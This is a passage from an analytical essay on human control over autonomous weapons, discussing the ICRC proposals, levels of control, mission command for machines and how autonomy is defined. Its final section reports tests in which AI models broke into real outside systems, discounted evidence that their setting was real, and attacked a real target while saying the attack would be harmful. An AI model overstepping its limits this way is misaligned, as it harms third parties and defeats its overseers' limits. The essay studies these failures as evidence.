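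Other supporters of human control doubt that existing law already requires it. In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) find no explicit rule requiring it in international humanitarian law. They think human rights law is more promising, because the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees a major human rights treaty, has questioned whether weapons without compassion and judgement are compatible with the right to life. But the committee did not answer the question, and Shany and Shereshevsky are unsure whether states would accept the argument. Their reading of humanitarian law seems the safer one. The humanitarian law treaty requires a human judgement about every attack, but it sets no limit on how large an attack may be, and Wood's officer also makes a judgement before launching.

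### The Red Cross and the strikes nobody can list

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) denies that autonomous weapons make decisions that belong to people. Like Wood, the ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It objects to autonomous weapons because the human makes that decision without knowing what it will lead to.

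According to the ICRC's revised edition of March 2026, a commander who doesn't know which strike will happen has to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful. The assessment has to cover the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, and any relevant change that the commander could reasonably foresee. In the radar case the box measured 20 km by 10 km, so the staff would have to consider every spot in 200 square kilometres where a crew might switch on a radar during the next two hours. That may be manageable in an empty desert, but near a town it soon becomes impossible. The ICRC concludes that only strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings can keep the number of possible outcomes small enough to assess.

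Some targets are hard to treat this way even in a small area. The law counts a tank or a warship as a military objective by its nature, but a farmhouse or a civilian lorry becomes one only through its use or intended use. A lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry refugees in the evening, and its shape and engine noise will be the same. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at that moment, perhaps seconds before the strike.

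The ICRC therefore asks states for two prohibitions:

- They should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose workings and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation is one example.
- They should ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the setting, which should contain no civilians or civilian objects. It also calls for effective human supervision, with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off or, where necessary, make it self-destruct. Wood's anti-tank weapon would meet the limit on targets and perhaps those on area, duration and scale. It would not meet the limit on setting, because farmland has barns and farmhouses on it even at night.

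The ICRC's earlier report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), states the underlying standard as a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and what the weapon does in a specific attack. Wood wants such a connection too, and much of the disagreement between Wood and the ICRC is about how close it has to be. The ICRC's position is less strict than requiring a human to decide on each attack, because within its limits a weapon could destroy a radar that nobody had picked out.

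### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account of the connection in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Wood quotes and criticises. Tracking requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing requires the system's actions to lead back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them.

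A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. If a radar crew has parked beside a clinic, a pilot might see the clinic and turn away, but a Harpy drone would dive regardless, so it fails tracking. It might still pass tracing if the officer who launched it knew that radars sometimes stand near clinics and that the drone could not detect them. The opposite case is a weapon that responds to the right reasons but is used by a guard who has no idea what it does. It fails tracing because its actions don't lead back to anyone who understood them.

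Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law demands or adjust to everything in their surroundings that matters morally.

Wood replies that the thermostat's owner controlled it even though it took no account of the visitor's medical condition. Wood concludes that people can have meaningful control over a device that tracks no moral reasons. Wood adds that international law requires a weapon's users to act on reasons but does not require the weapon itself to track them.

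The thermostat example shows that ordinary control doesn't require tracking. But campaigners added the word "meaningful" because they thought ordinary control was too little where lives are at stake. The thermostat did what its owner had set it to do, yet the owner would have prevented the result. A cold office is easily remedied, but a weapon that goes wrong in the same way kills people, which is what the demand for control is meant to prevent.

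Wood has a better point about projectiles. A shell in flight does not respond to reasons either, so if the condition applied to the device alone, it would rule out nearly everything that soldiers fire. It makes more sense to apply it to the weapon together with the people who use it. The officer who keeps the anti-tank weapon in its box during the harvest is responding to a moral reason, so the officer and the weapon together track such reasons until launch, but not afterwards. For a shell, that gap lasts a minute or so and few new reasons can arise, but for the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, it can last nine hours. On this reading, tracking is a matter of degree, and Wood's limits on time and place are a way to improve it.

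### Control that varies with the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) try to build a set of rules that fits this variety. They first identify three roles for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the human makes sure a court could hold somebody criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, and not an artefact, takes decisions about life, limb and property.

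The argument for the first role is that machines make mistakes that people rarely would. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems have made them mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Hardly any person would make those errors, so even if a weapon made fewer errors than soldiers on average, a human could still catch some of them. This is a good argument for having someone look at the target, but it assumes that the person has a clear enough view and enough time to notice the error.

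The model then has five levels of control, adapted from work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The numbering below follows an earlier version, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019).

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests possible targets | Chooses which of them to attack |
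| L3 | Selects targets | Must approve them before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets within the goals set for the mission | Nothing after activation |

By default, every weapon would need L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are orderly enough, L4 might be enough. L3 might be enough for planned strikes on targets that people have already chosen, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for weapons that target people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon harder to predict, which is a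 reason to require L1 or L2.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5, with one qualification. They concede that limits set beforehand could be enough if they are so strict that the weapon's targeting decisions can be reliably traced to a person. They use homing missiles to show where they would draw the line. If a crew fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the crew has chosen the targets, so this is L1. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out, and attacks what it finds there. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, because the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but think the missile selects the targets.

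They also report that an early Brimstone, which had only this mode, did not meet the rules of engagement for the war in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser. This evidence is useful because it comes from an armed force that wanted to use the weapon. But insurgents in Afghanistan lived among civilians, and the same air force might have judged the original missile differently against a column of tanks in open country.

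Unlike the ICRC's proposals, which permit whatever they do not prohibit, subject to limits, this model forbids whatever states have not expressly allowed. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer this strict default so that no government can exploit a gap. They hope the exceptions will make the rule easier for military powers to accept. This may be optimistic, because a state that already has a kill-box missile would need other states' permission to keep using it in that mode.

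### The freedom not to shoot

Some of these arguments would weaken if machines became much better at telling targets from civilians. Moyes's argument would not, because it concerns what the law requires of people. Shany and Shereshevsky's would not either, because they assume that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and still find a strong reason against using them.

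Their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is a story in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires them to. Each lawful killing therefore depends on the choice of a person, who can decide against it up to the last moment, out of pity, on principle or on a whim. As Shany and Shereshevsky describe it, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever it is instructed and legally permitted to attack, and once it is on its way, nobody can choose to spare a target. They argue that this offends the dignity of the people targeted, who can no longer hope that someone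 will spare them. They also argue that war may change from a selective use of lawful force into the constant use of all lawful force against every legitimate target.

According to older arguments from dignity, a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, or only human deliberation can justify a killing. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a reply by the philosopher Susanne Burri, who thinks that a robot, like a lion hunting its prey, shows no disrespect. They object that this reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Shany and Shereshevsky instead doubt the older arguments because people also deliberated when they programmed and launched the machine. They are more interested in the argument from compassion, but anyone who makes it must also account for soldiers' anger and cruelty. Basing the case on choice avoids that difficulty, because the choice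 need not be kind. But the freedom to refrain would be worth very little to the man on the trench if soldiers never used it, so the argument still seems to depend on mercy.

Suppose engineers programmed a drone to ignore anyone who is unarmed, undressed or running away. It might spare more people than soldiers do, since probably many soldiers fired for each one who, like Orwell, did not. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a weapon would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also suggest that something would still be missing, because the drone's restraint would follow a script. Orwell's did not, and it is unlikely that anybody would have thought to write a rule for the situation he faced. That difference is real, but it can't matter much to the person who is spared.

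An autonomous weapon does not have to attack everything the law permits. It attacks what matches its settings, and people can make those narrower than the law. If tanks and lorries are both lawful targets, an officer who sets the weapon to attack tanks but not lorries has already decided to spare many lorry drivers.

Artillery is a harder test, and Shany and Shereshevsky do not discuss it. If a battery had shelled Orwell's trench from fifteen kilometres away, none of the gunners would have seen the man with the trousers, and nobody could have spared him once the shells were in the air. Yet few people think that artillery violates human dignity for this reason. One answer is that the gunners could have refused to fire. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, wants to protect the freedom not to "pull the trigger, push the button, or throw a grenade". But the officer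 with the drone could also have refused to launch it.

The difference must therefore be how much a single refusal covers. The gunners decide about one trench at one moment, while an officer who sends a drone to hunt soldiers through a valley for six hours accepts or refuses everything that might happen there in one decision. This is a real objection to long hunts over wide areas, but it returns to the earlier point about descriptions and targets. It is also weaker when the target is an object, such as a missile, that no one would spare out of pity. The argument supports the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people better than it supports requiring a human decision on every attack.

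This view also fits badly with Roff and Moyes's premise about the button. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that the formal ability to refuse is what matters, even if a soldier nearly always follows the machine's recommendation. A person who presses "fire" without understanding could have declined, so on their account that person still has the freedom to refuse. They accept that autonomous weapons might justify giving up this freedom if they greatly reduced suffering in war, but they want states to make a strong case first.

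### Is it a ban in disguise?

Wood accuses some advocates of presenting a ban as a standard of control. If a human must control each individual attack, no weapon that works off the loop can comply. Wood argues that the rule would also outlaw defences that almost nobody objects to, such as active protection systems, which destroy rockets just before they hit a vehicle, and guns that shoot down missiles. It might even ban ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads, if each warhead's strike counted as an attack.

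Some advocates openly call for a ban. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic call for control over individual attacks and state that only a prohibition can guarantee it. Article 36 had also called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012, a year before its paper on British policy. Wood can still object that the ban would cover too much.

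The warhead example rests on a misreading of the advocates' position. Article 36 accepted from the beginning that one attack can include several targets, and Wood notes that the law also uses the word "attack" this way. So a shell that releases two warheads over one tank column does not need two decisions.

Advocates give several answers on missile defences. Article 36 knew in 2013 that ships already carried such guns, and did not ask the Royal Navy to remove them. It reported the usual justification for these weapons, that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs. But it complained that Britain had never said what those limits should be, and feared that without them the same argument would be used to justify more and more weapons. Article 36's later paper *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) asked the government to explain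 how human control works for weapons it already has.

Campaigners have also moved towards a mixture of bans and limits. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) takes a hard line against some technologies and would require users of the rest to control when, where and for how long a weapon operates. When the ICRC first proposed its two prohibitions, along with rules for other systems, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed them as a significant development. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* also called for "prohibitions and regulations". Most missile defences would remain legal under such rules. The ICRC reports that armed forces supervise almost all of their autonomous weapons in real time, and that missile-defence operators can cancel or suspend an attack.

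Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with the problem most directly. They name America's Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and Germany's MANTIS, which protects bases from shells, as candidates for an exception at L4. But they warn that as weapons get faster, a supervisor may have only the illusion of control. The warning applies to these defences too, because a sailor with a few seconds to stop a Phalanx gun will seldom have time to judge whether its target is the right one.

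These answers permit missile defences, but they somewhat weaken the principle. No human decides whether to fire at each incoming missile. The crew switches the gun on and it fires at whatever matches its settings, just as a Harpy attacks radars. If an hour of missile defence counts as one attack, an air force can say the same of an hour's hunt for radars. Advocates can reply that a missile has nobody inside it, that the sea around a warship is usually empty and that a sailor can switch the gun off. Those are good reasons to treat the two weapons differently, but they concern the risk of a wrong strike and the chance of stopping it, not whether a human chose the target.

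## The view that machines should be commanded rather than controlled

Wood and the campaigners both want a person to decide what a weapon will strike, but they disagree about when the person must decide. Hepworth and colleagues, four researchers in Australia, start instead from the way armies treat human subordinates. A captain who sends a lieutenant to take a hill explains the purpose of the operation, sets limits, states how much risk is acceptable and leaves the rest to the lieutenant, without approving each shot or writing rules for every situation. Hepworth and colleagues think commanders should treat capable machines in much the same way, and want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control" as the standard.

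They take meaningful human control to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene, which is narrower than the version Horowitz and Scharre defend. Their objections are mostly practical. Constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or attack, and a person who has to follow every step slows the machine to human speed. They also find it paradoxical to build a machine for its autonomy and then not let it act autonomously.

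These are good objections to requiring a supervisor, but Wood doesn't require one. Hepworth and colleagues disagree with Wood about what the machine receives at launch. They imagine a commander giving it a purpose, whereas Wood has an officer give it settings.

### Six principles of mission command

The principles of mission command, the doctrine behind the captain's order, vary from army to army. Hepworth and colleagues compare the doctrine of NATO and five national armies and identify six principles that recur. They then ask which of these a machine can meet, starting from Robert Bunker's ratings in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). Bunker was doubtful. One reason, according to a summary by the Association of the United States Army, which published the paper, is that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

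| Principle | What it requires among people | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinates have confidence in each other, based on competence | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Everyone understands the problem they have to solve | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Subordinates know the purpose, method and end state, and can act on them without new orders | Yes and no | Yes |
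| Mission orders | Orders state what to achieve, not how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates have a duty to act independently towards the end state, within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within limits |
| Risk acceptance | Commanders weigh the risks of acting and of not acting, then act decisively | Yes | Yes |

"Functional confidence" means the commander relies on the machine because it has behaved predictably within known limits. The machine needs a working model of the mission's goals and constraints, but it doesn't have to understand the mission as a soldier would.

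Little evidence supports the higher ratings. Hepworth and colleagues mention recent advances in AI, but they argue for the ratings mainly from an invented story. They also admit that research on shared understanding has measured only how well people understand machines, and that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Bunker's "yes and no" seems the better answer for any machine that exists today.

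### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

In the story, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Headquarters refuses to send a helicopter because of enemy air defences. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle with AI software as an ambulance.

1. The commander doesn't enter a route but explains the mission aloud, including the priorities, the limits and the end state, which is to get the soldier to a surgeon.
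2. The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, the second runs partly under trees and may have debris on it, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow.
3. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back if its exposure rises above the agreed level. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.
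4. The vehicle repeats the mission back, as a soldier would, and sets off.
5. The track is dusty, and the plumes could give the vehicle away. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and informs the commander, who agrees.
6. A fallen tree blocks the track. A detour that keeps the vehicle hidden would add 7 per cent. It sends a message, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message fails.
7. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. Partway along, the commander receives the message and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

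Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative. The vehicle went beyond a limit to serve the larger intent, as they would expect a good human subordinate to do.

The case is easier than it looks, though. The vehicle wasn't shooting at anyone, and the commander had already ranked concealment above speed and had asked the vehicle to notify, not to wait for permission. A programmer could have covered the situation with one line telling the vehicle to take the hidden route if nobody answers.

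Suppose instead that the machine is the drone from the radar example, and that it detects a radar two kilometres outside its search box when it has no radio contact. Destroying the radar would serve the commander's intent, but the planners may have ended the box there because a town begins on the other side. Breaking this limit might kill the people it was protecting, a much greater harm than the few minutes that might be lost by breaking a limit on journey time.

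### Orders written in advance

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier and more cautious proposal by Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Devitt argues that some autonomous systems, such as defences against missiles or cyberattacks, act too fast for anyone to follow, while others, such as a vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. In both cases a person can't think properly while the machine is acting, so Devitt wants people to do their thinking beforehand.

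A commander would sign an "advance control directive" to govern a machine during a period when nobody can intervene. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. In the simulation, they would slow down fast machines and speed up slow ones until a person could judge each decision.

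The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would set out the legal obligations and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It would also state whether the manufacturer or the commander is responsible for each function. The rest would cover safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep for later review.

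Devitt holds that a commander is morally responsible only if they decided freely, knew the relevant facts and were capable of the task, so a signature alone is not enough. Doctors undermine a patient's directive when they tell the patient too little. Similarly, a commander who received selective information, or ticked a box because the software recommended it, hasn't really authorised what follows. This test is more demanding than asking whether somebody approved the mission, and it would be worth having even for weapons with quite simple settings.

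Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. War is not much more predictable, but Devitt hopes that a machine can be limited to a few functions for which people can plan. The comparison is also weak because relatives and doctors in a hospital read the directive and work out what the patient would have wanted, whereas a weapon out of contact has to apply its directive without anyone there to interpret it.

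Devitt's machine therefore gets less freedom than the ambulance in the story. Orders for people leave room for interpretation, but Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options and authorise a path for each. The machine cannot depart from those orders. Yet Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, and concludes that autonomous systems need to be agile too. It is hard to have both, because a long list of authorised paths is still a detailed plan and fails in the same way when something happens that isn't on the list.

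### Can a machine act on intent without interpreting it?

Wood could readily accept Devitt's directive, since it amounts to a very thorough set of operational constraints and targeting parameters. The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Wood's view that a weapon only carries out its user's settings, because a commander's intent is not a setting. Before a machine can act on "open a safe corridor by dawn", something has to work out what that order requires in the current situation.

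It matters a great deal when a machine interprets its orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize for software to direct groups of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wants troops to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors" (Defense One, 2026). Suppose such software turns a spoken order into a search area, a class of target and a time limit, and an officer checks and corrects these before launch. The software has interpreted the order, but the officer has still chosen the settings, so Wood would have little reason to object.

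If the machine loses radio contact after launch and a limit conflicts with the goal, it has to determine which of the two the commander would rather give up, and nobody can check its answer. Wood could reply that the machine is still only running a program. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the weapon carries out its user's purpose, which requires the user to foresee reasonably well what the weapon will do. For the same reason, Wood thinks that nobody should use weapons with open-ended programs.

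Hepworth and colleagues disagree on both points. They think a robot that can take only a few actions in very constrained settings "will offer little utility for a commander". They also accept that people may be unable to predict what an AI-enabled machine will do, so they would shape its decisions by building in constraints and preferences like those that guide the commander. An armed force therefore can't defend the same weapon with both arguments. If its officers need the weapon to understand their intent, they can't foresee what it will do, so they can't claim to have settled the strike beforehand.

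### An order to hold a bridge

Suppose a commander orders a group of armed robots to hold a bridge until dawn and let nobody cross. The commander wants to keep enemy tanks out of the town behind it. At three in the morning, while the enemy is jamming the radio, two hundred refugees arrive, some on foot and some on trailers behind tractors. A sergeant with the same order would realise that it was meant to stop tanks, and would probably let the refugees through after a search.

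On Wood's approach, the officer would have set the robots to attack armoured vehicles. The robots would ignore the people on foot, who don't match that target type, but a tractor might match it. Wood would blame the officer for using such a weapon on a road that refugees were likely to take. On Devitt's approach, the planners would probably have thought of refugees and written an instruction to hold fire. Devitt wants directives to cover what a machine should not do and when it should help. He gives the example of an autonomous vessel that could help a stranded boat but would reveal its position by doing so.

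A machine that acts on intent could do better than either if it inferred that "nobody" meant "no enemy". But if enemy tanks then appeared close behind the refugees, the rule of proportionality would require someone to weigh the expected harm to the refugees against the value of holding the bridge that night, and only the machine would be there to do it. Hepworth and colleagues expect designers to build in the values of the country that makes the machine. Those values would have to cover how many refugees' lives a bridge is worth, which commanders seldom specify in their orders.

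The sergeant might get this wrong too, but would have more to go on, such as what the commander said last week or how the commander reacted when civilians died at another crossing. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, favours applying mission command to autonomous weapons but similarly thinks that people are better than machines at grasping guidance that isn't "easily programmable". When a weapon works close to its operator, the operator can handle such guidance, but a weapon that works alone would need the intent, the rules of engagement and the law in its software, along with sensors good enough to judge whether a strike is legal.

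Reading an order for its purpose can also go wrong when the commander chose the wording for a reason. Perhaps the commander wrote "nobody" because engineers had mined the near end of the bridge. Robots that let the refugees cross would send them into the mines. The sergeant could make the same mistake, but might at least wonder why the order was so absolute.

One compromise would let machines depart from their orders only to hold fire. The drone then couldn't leave its box to attack a radar, but the robots could spare the refugees even if a careless officer had told them to fire on anyone who crossed. The rule wouldn't help with the mines. It would also give an enemy a reason to drive refugees ahead of the tanks, so a commander who adopted it would have to accept losing some bridges.

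### Trust and disobedience

Mission command also relies on accountability, which machines lack because they cannot answer for their actions and have no career to lose. A lieutenant who disobeys an order for the sake of its purpose will have to justify the decision afterwards, and could lose a career over it. That gives the lieutenant a reason to be careful and the captain a reason to trust the lieutenant's judgement.

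Hepworth and colleagues concede that trust between commander and machine can't be mutual, but they think one-way trust may be enough if people have tested and certified the machine, have trained with it, and can check what it did. They hold that responsibility never passes to the machine, even when it disobeys. The commander keeps authority over the mission, and a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's deployment. They would give robots the equivalent of a rank, partly to show which missions each one is fit for.

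In principle, this answer settles who should take the blame, though whether a court could convict a commander for a departure that nobody foresaw is a separate legal question. It does less to replace the lieutenant's reason to be careful. Testing is the obvious substitute, but it is hardest to do for situations that nobody anticipated, which are where initiative matters most.

Experience with a machine can also create confidence for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might conclude that it has grown attached to the sergeant, when a quirk in its software makes it favour familiar data. Michael reports a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which US troops who direct air strikes saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. Those with more experience of drones were more likely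 to prefer them. This is some evidence that familiarity matters, but the survey measured only the troops' preferences, so it can't show whether the drones deserved more trust.

It is also uncertain whether armies would use such machines to delegate more. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that new technology and faster battles may concentrate command at the political or strategic level and bypass the staff who now advise on decisions. A general who could state an intent directly to a thousand machines would have less need of the captains and lieutenants who now interpret orders and sometimes object to them.

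## The view that more capable AI will loosen the tie to human purpose, and the reply that this is speculation

A machine that has to work out what its commander wants can misjudge it, and a more capable machine can do more harm when it does. Some people therefore expect general-purpose AI to loosen the tie between an officer's purpose and a weapon's strikes, even if that tie is tight for a Harpy. Others reply that weapons run by such AI are speculative, and that discussing them draws attention away from the weapons armies already use. Governments have a stake in this argument because, if "autonomous" covers only machines that nobody has built, a government gives up nothing by promising never to own an autonomous weapon.

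### Definitions that put autonomy in the future

British military doctrine of the 2010s called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Under this definition, the Harpy was merely automated because it compares signals with a stored list without understanding intent, and so was the Brimstone missile when it searched a kill box. The Ministry of Defence could therefore assure the public that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Enemark objects that the definition seems to cover only weapons under the overall control of a highly sophisticated future AI.

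China set the bar higher still. In a position paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It evolves, which means that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

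China publicly supported a ban that year, but defined the banned weapons by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call "technologically and logically implausible". An army has little reason to want a weapon it can't stop or aim, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so China would have given up nothing under such a ban.

The table applies the American definition and the two stricter ones to three weapons.

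| Weapon | American definition | British doctrine of the 2010s | Chinese criteria of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | Not autonomous, because it understands no intent | Outside, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
| Anti-tank weapon that goes on learning after launch | Autonomous | Not autonomous, for the same reason | Outside, if anyone can switch it off |
| Software that turns a spoken order into drone strikes, with an abort button | Autonomous, if it picks the individual targets | Probably autonomous | Outside, because of the button |

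As the last row shows, the British definition was meant to describe something far off, but it now comes close to describing both the machine that Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to have and the software in the Pentagon's prize competition.

Both governments have since changed their positions. The Lords committee found in December 2023 that Britain had no working definition and urged the government to adopt one, but ministers declined. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five features, and acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. In September 2026 the Geneva experts adopted a definition that requires neither an understanding of intent nor self-evolution, and neither Britain nor China blocked it. A Harpy now meets the agreed definition, although agreeing to it does not oblige anyone to give up a weapon.

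### The case for judging weapons that exist

Enemark, a professor of international relations, wanted Britain to bring its definition closer to the American one. In Enemark's view, the phrase "fully autonomous" obscures the fact that giving a machine a few more functions may already reduce human control too far. Enemark's main example is the Harpy, which apparently cannot call off a strike if people unexpectedly come close to the target radar. Enemark also worries about any weapon whose operator can hand over target selection by flicking a switch, because control that is so easy to give away is less meaningful. Neither problem depends on future advances in AI.

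Artificial general intelligence, by contrast, seemed "highly speculative" to Enemark and so less relevant to the committee. Enemark used the term for a single system with human-level intelligence that controls a complex combination of functions. Enemark said the committee should, for practical purposes, think of AI as a narrow machine that takes over one specific function from a person.

A related complaint is that people argue about "AI" as if it were one thing. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI by what it does. Some systems process intelligence or propose targets. Others guide a weapon over the last mile, control it through a whole engagement, or coordinate a swarm. Others handle logistics and office work. An objection to one kind may not apply to another. Clearview AI, for example, has offered Ukraine a facial-recognition system, for which it claims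 to have collected two billion pictures of faces from Russian social media. The system's reliability is unclear, which matters a great deal if soldiers use it to decide who is an enemy. But doubts about facial recognition are not a reason to reject software that steers a drone the last few hundred metres to a tank an operator has already picked.

Wood and colleagues have a strong point about the weapons discussed so far, since nobody can learn from reading about chatbots whether the anti-tank weapon in D-14 will confuse a tank with a bulldozer. But part of Enemark's argument is out of date, because general-purpose models now do many jobs that used to need separate programs. Anthropic, an American AI company, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of its Claude models. Claude can also carry out tasks without continual direction when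 people give it access to software tools. A single system that handles a complex combination of functions is therefore no longer speculative, whether or not one calls it general intelligence.

This also weakens the objection to lumping different systems together. A tank recogniser and a program that schedules repairs have little in common, so a fault in one is no evidence of a fault in the other. But if the same model writes reports, plans operations and directs drones, a fault introduced in training could affect all three uses.

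*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It doesn't follow that language models are choosing targets for weapons in flight, because there is still a gap between a model that helps to plan an operation and one that carries out the strikes.

### Giving a machine a goal instead of a target

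People who expect the tie to loosen argue that the more capable a machine is, the less an order by itself determines what happens. The weapon in D-14 could only strike things that matched the officer's description. If an officer instead told a general-purpose model in charge of fifty drones to keep the enemy's armour from reaching the river by dawn, the model would make its own plan, which is called full mission autonomy. It could attack the tanks, but it could also destroy a bridge, burn the fuel lorries or block a road by bringing down a building. The officer may not have thought about most of these options, and a more capable model will find more of them.

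The officer could add limits, as Wood recommends, but the model would need to respect them, and the second part of the argument is about whether it would. Engineers wrote the Harpy's list of signals and can read it, but nobody wrote down what a language model will do in each situation. Developers train it on many examples and hope that it behaves similarly elsewhere. War produces many situations that the training didn't cover, and the enemy will try to create more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a case discussed below, records as undisputed that such models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little or no supervision. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models,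 wrote that training meant to make models behave as intended "often generalizes poorly".

Developers published some evidence of this in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The UK AI Security Institute examined a separate incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, the model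 often said that attacking would be harmful.

The models in these tests kept working towards the goals the testers had set, rather than goals of their own, but went past limits that the testers took for granted. The equivalent for a weapon would be a drone that finds a radar two kilometres outside its search box and attacks it. The British result in particular casts doubt on controlling a weapon by explaining its limits to it, because a model may describe a limit correctly and still not keep to it.

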